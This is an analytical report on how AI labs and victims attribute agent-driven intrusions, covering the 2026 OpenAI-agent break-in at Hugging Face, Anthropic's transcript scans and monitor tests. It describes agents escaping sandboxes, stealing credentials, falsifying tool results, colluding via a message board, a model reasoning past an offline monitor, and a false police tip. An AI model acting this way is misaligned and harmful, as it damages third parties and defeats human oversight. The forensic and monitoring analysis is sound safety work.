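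Without such protection, the next best safeguard is a second record that the model and its agent software cannot write to, such as an egress log from separate network equipment or the victim's own log. Anyone who wanted to hide an intrusion would then have to falsify several records kept by different parties and make them agree.

### Matching the victim's evidence to the developer's records

A developer may have complete and accurate logs and still be unable to tell which entry, if any, belongs to the incident. It can try to match entries to the incident by account, address, credential, distinctive string or time.

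An account links sessions that would otherwise look unrelated. Sometimes it also identifies a person. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. But the victim never sees the account, so someone has to find it by other means, and it may then belong to an innocent customer. Anthropic describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Another account turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated users.

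IP addresses can link the victim's logs to the developer's if the same machine attacks the victim and calls the model. If the operator routes either connection through a relay, the addresses differ and the match fails.

A stolen credential is much better evidence. If a secret key from the victim's server appears in a transcript dated before anyone had published the key, the model's session almost certainly had some contact with the intrusion. The date matters because keys get shared. In the AISI tests, two labs' models used the same credential.

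Any other long random string, such as a session identifier, works just as well. There are about 10³¹ possible strings of twenty lower-case letters and digits, so two unrelated records will essentially never share a random one. Names are far less useful. A search for "Hugging Face" would return records from a huge number of programmers with no connection to the incident and, after July 2026, from everyone who had asked a chatbot about the news. A search can also miss a string that was part of the incident if the agent's software encoded it, shortened it or never sent it back to the model.

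One matching timestamp is weak evidence, but many together can be very strong. Suppose an intruder reached its victim through a shared service, such as a public software registry, and the victim has twelve timestamps accurate to the second. A lab checks its egress log and finds that its machines contacted the service in all twelve seconds. The lab's machines contact this service in 10% of all seconds. If the lab was not involved in the intrusion, each timestamp would match by chance with probability 0.1, and all twelve would match with probability 0.1¹², or one in a trillion, provided the matches are independent.

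The twelve matches probably aren't independent, because automated systems tend to work in bursts. Suppose the lab's machines contact the service in every second of one hour in ten and make no contact the rest of the time, so that they are active in 10% of all seconds. If the victim's twelve timestamps fall within a single minute, they will nearly always be all inside a busy hour or all outside one. The chance of twelve accidental matches is then about one in ten, the same as for a single timestamp. Office hours have a milder effect. If a lab's machines make all their contacts in an eight-hour working day, in 30% of those seconds, they also average 10% overall, but the timestamps of an intrusion during the same eight hours would all match by chance with probability 0.3¹², rather than 0.1¹².

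Clock error makes chance matches much more likely. If each timestamp could be off by up to two seconds either way, the lab has to count any contact within a five-second window as a match. The chance of at least one contact in that window is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the error could be up to ten seconds, the window grows to 21 seconds and the chance to 89%. A fixed error in one clock weakens the evidence much less, because the investigator can try each of the 21 possible corrections on all twelve timestamps at once.

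| Assumption | Chance that all twelve match although the lab is uninvolved |
|---|---|
| Independent timestamps, exact clocks | One in a trillion |
| One clock wrong by a fixed, unknown amount of up to ten seconds | At most about one in 48 billion |
| Lab and intruder both active only in the same eight hours of the day | About one in 1.9 million |
| Each timestamp separately off by up to two seconds | About one in 45,000 |
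| All activity in three separate bursts | One in 1,000 |
| All activity in one burst | One in 10 |
| Each timestamp separately off by up to ten seconds | About one in 4 |

A relay makes timestamp matching less reliable. It holds each request for an unpredictable time before passing it on, which has the same effect as clock error. It also serves other people, so a perfect match may show only that the lab and the intruder were using the same busy relay. Chance matches also become more likely as an investigator compares the victim's timestamps with more candidates. With two seconds of clock error and 1,000 customers as active as the lab in the example, there is about a 2% chance that at least one uninvolved customer matches all twelve.

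Transcripts may not record when each action happened. Those that OpenAI gave METR had only approximate start and end times, so METR reconstructed the times of individual actions and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

A lab trying to clear itself can use the same comparison in reverse, much as Lin suggests for institutions that monitor their own traffic. If the clocks are accurate and the egress log covers every route out of the lab's machines, a single victim timestamp with no corresponding connection shows that the request did not come from those machines. This argument is much simpler than the one from twelve coincidences. However, a lab that contacts the service in nearly every second is unlikely to find such a timestamp. The argument also clears only the lab's own machines, not its customers' agents.

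### The espionage campaign of 2025

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is an example of attribution from customer accounts. In mid-September, one of its automated detection systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, prompting a human investigation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded against a handful. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

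Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress more detail that December, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The attackers had split the work into small pieces across many accounts and disguised their connections by routing them through a network they controlled. Anthropic noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and its investigation took ten days. That is at most 24 days in total, so even records kept for only 30 days would have lasted until the investigation ended.

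Anthropic made two attributions, based on different evidence. There was little doubt that the model was Claude, since the sessions were on Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic also judged with high confidence that the operators worked for the Chinese state, based on technical evidence from the disguised network, the choice of targets, and the operators' habits. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the usage logs showed the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that there was further evidence he could not disclose.

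Anthropic also estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. Nobody outside the company could check this. In its first summary, Anthropic gave the peak as "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first figure was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand, but readers without access to the logs could not have checked either one.

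Security researchers complained about this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as an attacker's addresses and tools. Toby Murray explained in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations use these to work out whether the same attackers have hit them too. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failure. SC Media said that statements from victims and confirmation by a government, among other things, would make the claims more convincing, but that their absence didn't make the claims false.

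Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, and had chosen not to publish them. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other frontier labs. Limited sharing is a reasonable way to protect potential victims, and it meant some outsiders could check part of the account, but it did not help Beaumont or anyone else without an agreement.

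Critics had less reason to doubt that Claude was involved than they would have had to doubt a denial, because companies don't usually invent stories about their products helping foreign spies (although the report also advertised Claude's capabilities). The investigation was also easier than the one a denial requires. Anthropic started with transcripts that named the targets and then looked for the victims, whereas a developer answering a victim's complaint has to use a few addresses and times to find one session among millions. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only Claude usage, so it could not have said whether the group was also using another company's model.

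Anthropic had partly changed its practice by September 2026, when its misuse report included attackers' network addresses and domains for several operations. A company that finds one of those addresses in its logs can conclude that it was probably a target. It would still need Anthropic's transcripts to confirm that Claude was issuing the commands.

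## How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was harder to attribute than the espionage campaign, because Hugging Face did not know who was behind the activity in its detailed logs, and OpenAI did not know that the transcripts it had from its own models described a real break-in.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, with some safeguards switched off, and intended the environment to have no direct internet access. The agents reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it held material that would help them pass. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from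 Hugging Face's publications.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet |
| 9 July | The agents take over a third party's machine, which they later use to attack Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | The agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent, model unknown |
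| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents are probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

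### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face used its first 17,000 or so recorded events to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The intruder had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend from many short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face concluded that it was an autonomous agent. Hugging Face also thought the software around the model had probably been built for security research, which was close to the truth.

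Hugging Face could not tell which model was involved. Its disclosure suggested either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, and the disclosure did not mention the possibility of a developer testing its own unreleased model. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face may have had good reasons not to publish that suspicion. The agent's sophistication would have been weak evidence, since it fits every developer of a very capable model, and all of their customers, equally well.

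Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims get. It could match the agent logs from the third party's machine to its own platform's logs. Its later timeline, as Schneier on Security quotes it, covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July alone. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agent sent its destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates them. These details show how the agent behaved, and perhaps what its goal was, but they don't identify the model, which was running somewhere else.

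Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. GLM-5.2 also helped the company decipher most of the agent's encrypted material.

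Analysing logs in-house also protects a victim that doesn't yet know whose model attacked it, because sending the logs to a developer's API may give evidence to the company the victim will later need to question.

### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch its agents. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. They advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the package server, and OpenAI's investigators found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

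By 16 July, some people at OpenAI knew that its agents had been breaking out of their environment during a hacking test, and Hugging Face had just described a break-in by an agent that seemed to use security-research software. But OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a possible victim. The report does not say whether anyone had considered that OpenAI might be the source.

Accounts differ on the date of this first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) places it on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Aaj TV's *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and others said the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI's earlier message may never have reached the people investigating.

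At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. OpenAI linked the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says that these attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that nothing at the time suggested a connection. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have traced the intrusion to its own models much later, or not at all.

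The August report shows that OpenAI spotted a different attack, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Most readers of OpenAI's first public statement would think it had spotted the break-in itself, because the statement described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026).

### The records that matched

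OpenAI's investigators found that an earlier ExploitGym run had stored a file with an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1. They traced the file to a single account there, which belonged to a stranger whose login details had leaked. The agents had been using the account to store and exchange material. The files preserved from it included credentials for Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It also said its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

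The two companies had therefore found three matches. How strongly the two credentials count as evidence depends on where they came from, which the report does not specify. The agents had used some credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed online, where anyone could find them, and others that the agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers. If the two credentials came from the servers, whoever held them was almost certainly connected to the intrusion. OpenAI's report concludes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

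A stranger could also have used the Organization 1 account, because its login details were in a public archive, but two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same leaked account in the same week. The server's name is the strongest of the three matches. An intruder with no connection to OpenAI would have little reason to mention the company's internal package server, except to mislead investigators. Together, the matches are very strong evidence that the attack involved OpenAI's research environment.

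They do not show which model was running there. OpenAI's report says that on 20 July the company judged the two incidents "likely related". A day later, it said publicly that "we now know" its models were responsible. The report does not explain what confirmed the link. Presumably investigators read the transcripts, which were easy to find once they knew which test to look at. METR reports that OpenAI later collected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, including references to Hugging Face's internal systems and to the third party's machine.

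The agents first successfully attacked a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, and OpenAI notified Hugging Face roughly nine days later. The alert came at most a day and a half before that notification, so for most of the nine days OpenAI did not know it had anything to investigate. Tom's Hardware's headline, based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, gives ten days because it counts to the public announcement.

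The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the companies' first accounts differed slightly. OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The August report reconciles these accounts by explaining that the agents used exposed credentials to upload datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The early disagreement is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the companies had not coordinated their stories. Their later accounts agree much more closely, but they don't independently confirm each other because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

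### What the report leaves out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about it. The report is almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's timeline contains code and evidence from its systems.

The report does not reproduce the matching log entries, which makes the attribution harder to check. Readers learn that a server name and an account appeared in both companies' records, but cannot see where or when. Organization 1 is anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask it who logged in to the account. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but does not say which ones.

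The report is also brief about whether the agents could have altered the evidence. On 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR, however, found falsified tool results in the transcripts it was given. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different records. The possibility of altered evidence does little to weaken the conclusion that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because Hugging Face's records also support it, but it is a reason for caution about claims that a particular agent took a particular step.

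### Which of OpenAI's models did it?

On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that it called "pre-release". A week later, it added that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, although "pre-release" had suggested a forthcoming product. The August report says that the prototype was comparable in scale to Sol, was trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and was the main driver of the intrusion.

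According to the report, the research model's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials online and shared them with the other agents. The research model's agents were also the first to extract a Hugging Face server's own secrets. They built the tool for controlling compromised servers remotely, took full control of a production machine, and reached private data, source code and the company's internal messaging platform. The report attributes the main chain of compromise to the research model, but it does not say which model ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers.

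GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did less, and partly built on what other agents had done. One checked exposed user credentials and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another reproduced an attack that other agents had worked out, ran code on a production server and collected temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from going much further. A third copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. A fourth took a credential from the agents' message board and read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. So a model that OpenAI sells ran its own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, although in this test it lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have.

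METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model and about 5% ran Sol. A broader search, for agents that had used the main message board, found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol, making Sol's share about 10%. These figures count agents and don't measure how much each model contributed. They also can't be used to work out which model was more likely to join in, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched. METR could not rule out that other models played a small part in the attack.

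Hugging Face probably could not have used its own logs to tell the two models apart, because their agents shared credentials and copied one another's methods. OpenAI can tell them apart because each agent belongs to a test run, and whoever starts a run chooses the model. An investigator can trace an action to a transcript, the transcript to a run, and the run to a model. OpenAI's report doesn't describe this procedure, but OpenAI almost certainly did something similar, since the report refers to "one GPT-5.6 agent".

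This works less well when agents share tools. OpenAI says that agents running one model or the other executed code on 41 Hugging Face servers, but it doesn't break that number down by model and clearly attributes only one server to Sol. The agents sent commands to compromised servers through a shared channel, so a server's records may show a command but not which agent wrote it.

Even a perfect record of who did what would not fully settle responsibility. The Sol agent that read the ten protected rows used a credential it had found on the message board. Its transcript can show that Sol read the rows, but not whether Sol would have got that far by itself. The research model's agents would probably have broken in without Sol's help, but it is less clear that Sol's agents would have broken in without help from the research model's agents. Rerunning the test to find out would require a model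 that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted.

"The internal research model" may also be more than one checkpoint, since the report refers to a family of such models and does not specify which checkpoints took part. OpenAI's staff reported that all work involving the family had stopped by 23 July, but the company later found one more checkpoint, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI apparently did not have a complete list of where its models were running, and it would have needed one to deny that any of them was involved.

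On 19 July, a third model's agents found secret key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to give themselves administrator access. This was an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, and was taking part in a separate test. An investigator who knew only which model had stolen the key would have attributed this access to the wrong model.

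### If OpenAI had denied it

If OpenAI had announced on 17 July that none of its models was involved, it might have believed this, because the alert that led it to discover their involvement didn't come until 19 July.

Hugging Face could not have proved otherwise. METR reports that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots on 10 July because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its machines presumably contacted the site all the time. The name of the package server would have been a better lead. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name or whether it recognised it as OpenAI's. Even if Hugging Face had recognised it, OpenAI could have replied that an outsider had broken into the server or planted the name, and Hugging Face had no transcripts to contradict this. The public had only Hugging Face's disclosure, which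 named neither the server nor the account.

OpenAI revealed its connection to the intrusion before understanding it, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials. A less candid company that worked out the connection first could have chosen not to contact Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly within a day and later widened its review to other tests, but Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI for the details. On 25 July, Delangue was publicly urging OpenAI to release them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

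The police might have got further. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to them, and they could have used their legal powers to demand records from Organization 1 and from the company hosting the third party's machine. Those records might have led back to OpenAI's network, disproving any claim that the attack never touched OpenAI's infrastructure. But the police would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts to establish that one of its models had written the commands.

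## Searching the records and finding nothing

A lab with complete logs and honest staff can still miss an incident, because a person, or more often a program, has to recognise it among a huge number of uneventful runs. The fourth premise of a denial, sensitivity, is that the search would have found any incident that occurred. Labs rarely publish anything that lets an outsider estimate a search's sensitivity. Anthropic has come closest, because in the summer of 2026 it searched its own tests for break-ins twice and then described what the first search had missed.

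### The July review

Anthropic's first review, prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, looked for test runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in Irregular's tests. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of those runs attacked the same company.

In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". Its search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, although the wording sounds like a complete list. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic called the 141,006 the runs "in which we believed" Claude could have had access. It explained that it had relied on "an agentic search" because there were a great many transcripts and it had wanted to disclose quickly. The term presumably means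 that an AI agent decided where to look.

Anthropic's staff discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In that run, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise from the same outside partner. It accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a machine belonging to a third party, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

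Eight failed attempts to quit are an obvious sign of trouble, and a simple search for failed commands would probably have found this run. But nobody had a reason to try that search beforehand.

The discovery also showed that Anthropic was wrong when it said in July that the earliest incidents dated from April. Members of Congress had complained in a letter to the company that, by its own account, an incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, but the January incident had gone undetected for about seven months.

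### Not looking in the right place, and not recognising what is there

The July review found three of the four incidents now known in this group of tests, or 75%. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result is barely consistent with a search that finds only one incident in five.

The true rate may well be lower than 75%, because the calculation leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. If the records contain two more, the July review found three out of six. Counting runs instead of incidents gives a higher rate, six out of seven, but four of those runs were near-repeats of one another, and a search that finds one of them will probably find the rest.

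The 75% also combines failures of coverage, where the review never opens a transcript, with failures of detection, where it opens one but misses the incident. The July review missed the January incident because it never opened that transcript. In the transcripts it did open, it found all three of the incidents that anyone has since identified, though three out of three is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%. The agent choosing the transcripts could also fairly be said to have failed to detect the ones with internet access, but the remedy would be the same. Reading the opened transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the January incident. Anthropic needed a full list of its test runs, compiled from a source other than the search itself, such as the records of the system that starts each run.

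### The scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training exercises, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that another agent starts.

Anthropic first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts with such signs, about 2% of the total. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

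Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it scanned 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that it took a search on this scale to find them. Anthropic found the fourth because people were preparing files for an outsider. The scan was the basis for its statement that there was nothing else as bad.

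The scan included "many" of the evaluations unrelated to hacking, so presumably not all of them, and Anthropic doesn't list customers' sessions among what it searched. Anthropic's statement is therefore evidence about its own runs, but little evidence about whether Claude's weights were used in an attack somewhere else.

The count excluded one incident that was already public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs that the UK AI Security Institute carried out. Anthropic was open about leaving this incident for a separate assessment. Still, "no other cases" was not true of all testing of Claude, because the count left out at least these nine runs.

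In an earlier announcement, on 31 August, Anthropic said it had run automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Where it had used its own sandbox tools, it reported finding no model that had broken out to reach external resources it shouldn't. It did find misconfigurations that models had made use of, but said none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The post described the three incidents reported in July and the one at the UK AI Security Institute. It did not describe the January break-in, although KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, dates the discovery of that break-in to August. The finding of no breakouts could still be true, because the January run was neither recent nor in Anthropic's own sandbox.

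### When the transcript persuades the reviewer

A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 75 years of full-time work. A lab with this many transcripts has to use AI to search them, so the sensitivity of the search depends on how well one model can judge what another did.

Anthropic tested this in September by running several of its monitors on the three incidents from July. One, an offline monitor that reads transcripts after the event, used Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter. It would probably have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, tool calls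 and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The same change had the opposite effect on the internal research model's transcript. The monitor had caught that incident because the model had written that it was causing harm. Without those words, the monitor flagged nothing.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Probably missed; about 1% of actions flagged | Caught | Caught; about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
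| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Nothing flagged | No figure published |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which checks actions before they run | 66% of actions blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

Luck seems to have played a part in the research model's case. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company's name, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. In many of the other replays, the model may have made no admission for the monitor to read.

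The classifiers in the last row would be useless for this search, despite their excellent results. The instructions alone triggered them, because a hacking exercise resembles real hacking, so they would have flagged practically every hacking test in the July review. A search that flags everything has perfect sensitivity, but reviewers still have to check every record.

The reviewer that Anthropic used in the big scan was evidently better than the offline monitor, since it did find the Mythos 5 incident. But both rely on one Claude model to interpret another's transcript, and the offline monitor's mistake is worrying. A model that reasons its way into doing something harmful leaves a transcript full of arguments that it did no harm. A monitor that accepts those arguments will do worst on the runs a lab most needs to find, and its average success rate on ordinary cases won't show this.

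One of Anthropic's experiments suggests another way to search the records. Researchers took the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident and showed them one at a time, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said it was dealing with a real system at only 1% of its actions. Anthropic was studying the model's bias and did not try this as a search method. The method would raise many false alarms in tests that are supposed to use the internet, but in tests that should be cut off from it, a reviewer who sees only the results might be much harder to mislead.

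### How far a clean search should lower suspicion

Suppose five labs have a model capable of some attack, and no evidence yet points to one more than another. Each starts with a 20% chance of being responsible. One of them searches its records and finds nothing.

Suppose there are 1,000 break-ins like this one, and the lab's model is responsible for 200 of them. A search with 75% sensitivity finds 150 of these and misses 50. We assume it raises no false alarms in the other 800 cases. The lab therefore reports a clean search 850 times, and its model is responsible in 50 of those, or about 6%.

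If *p* is the probability of involvement before the search and *s* is the search's sensitivity, the probability after a clean search is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]. The sensitivity depends on both how much the lab searches and how reliably it recognises an incident in what it searches. A lab that searches 90% of the places where its model could have run, and would recognise 95% of the incidents there, has an overall sensitivity of 85.5%. If the probability of involvement was 20% before the search, a clean result lowers it to about 3.5%.

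| Search | Overall sensitivity | Probability after a clean search, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search at all | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Bottom of the interval for the July review | 19% | 17% | 45% |
| July review, three of four found | 75% | 6% | 20% |
| 90% coverage, 95% detection | 85.5% | 3.5% | 13% |
| Near-perfect search | 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

The 75% for the July review comes from Anthropic's own tests. A search for one customer's session could do far worse, because the lab may have deleted the transcript or never stored it.

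The last column is for a lab that already has some evidence against it. OpenAI would have been in that position if Hugging Face had published the name of the package server. If a search finds nothing, such a lab still has a one-in-five chance of being responsible, even though the same search would clear a random suspect reasonably well.

In the example with 90% coverage and 95% detection, perfecting coverage would lower the 3.5% to 1.2%, while perfecting detection would lower it only to 2.4%. Labs may still be tempted to work on detection because it is the more interesting problem.

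A lab's clean search does less to clear it if the other labs' searches also come back clean. If one of five equally likely labs must be responsible and all five report clean searches of equal quality, the probability for each is still 20%, and the only new information is that one of the searches failed. In practice there are other suspects, such as someone running an open-weight model, and five clean searches would shift suspicion towards them.

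### Planting cases for the search to find

The second scan found all four known incidents, which shows that it wasn't broken but not much more. Its designers knew what the four looked like and could have adjusted the scan until it found them. Known incidents are also likely to be easier to find, since someone has already found them. Even without these problems, finding four out of four would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%.

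Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the scan. It could measure one by having a separate team create transcripts of break-ins, mix them into the real records without telling the searchers, and count how many the search finds. If the search found all of 60 planted transcripts, the team could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of cases like those. If it found all of 300, that limit would fall to about 1%.

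Dropping files into a folder that the searchers plan to read would test only detection. To test coverage, the team would have to start harmless runs everywhere the lab uses its models, against machines whose owners had agreed, and check whether the transcripts reached the searchers. One such run among the tests that the July review overlooked might have exposed the gap before Anthropic published.

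Anthropic already has material it could use. For the September assessment, it built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, producing about 123 transcripts of serious misbehaviour that harmed nobody. In all of them, the model expressed a belief that the situation was in some way fake, which is the kind of reasoning that misled the offline monitor.

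Planted cases are also limited, because a team can only plant what it can imagine. Anthropic concedes that before the summer it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. So a team planting cases in June would probably have left out anything like the Mythos 5 incident.

Two teams searching separately could estimate how many incidents they both missed. Suppose one finds ten incidents, the other finds twelve, and eight are the same. A method ecologists use to count animals would estimate the total as 10 × 12 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed about one. The method works only if the teams are independent, and two teams that both use Claude to read transcripts may well miss the same things.

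### How bad an incident has to be before a lab reports it

On 28 September, Anthropic found in its own test logs that another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved homicide, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the company had said it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

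Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it opened a page with a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

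A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip and nine days after the company found it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

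Two days later, Anthropic disclosed the tip and three other kinds of misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and it considered them "significantly less severe" than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

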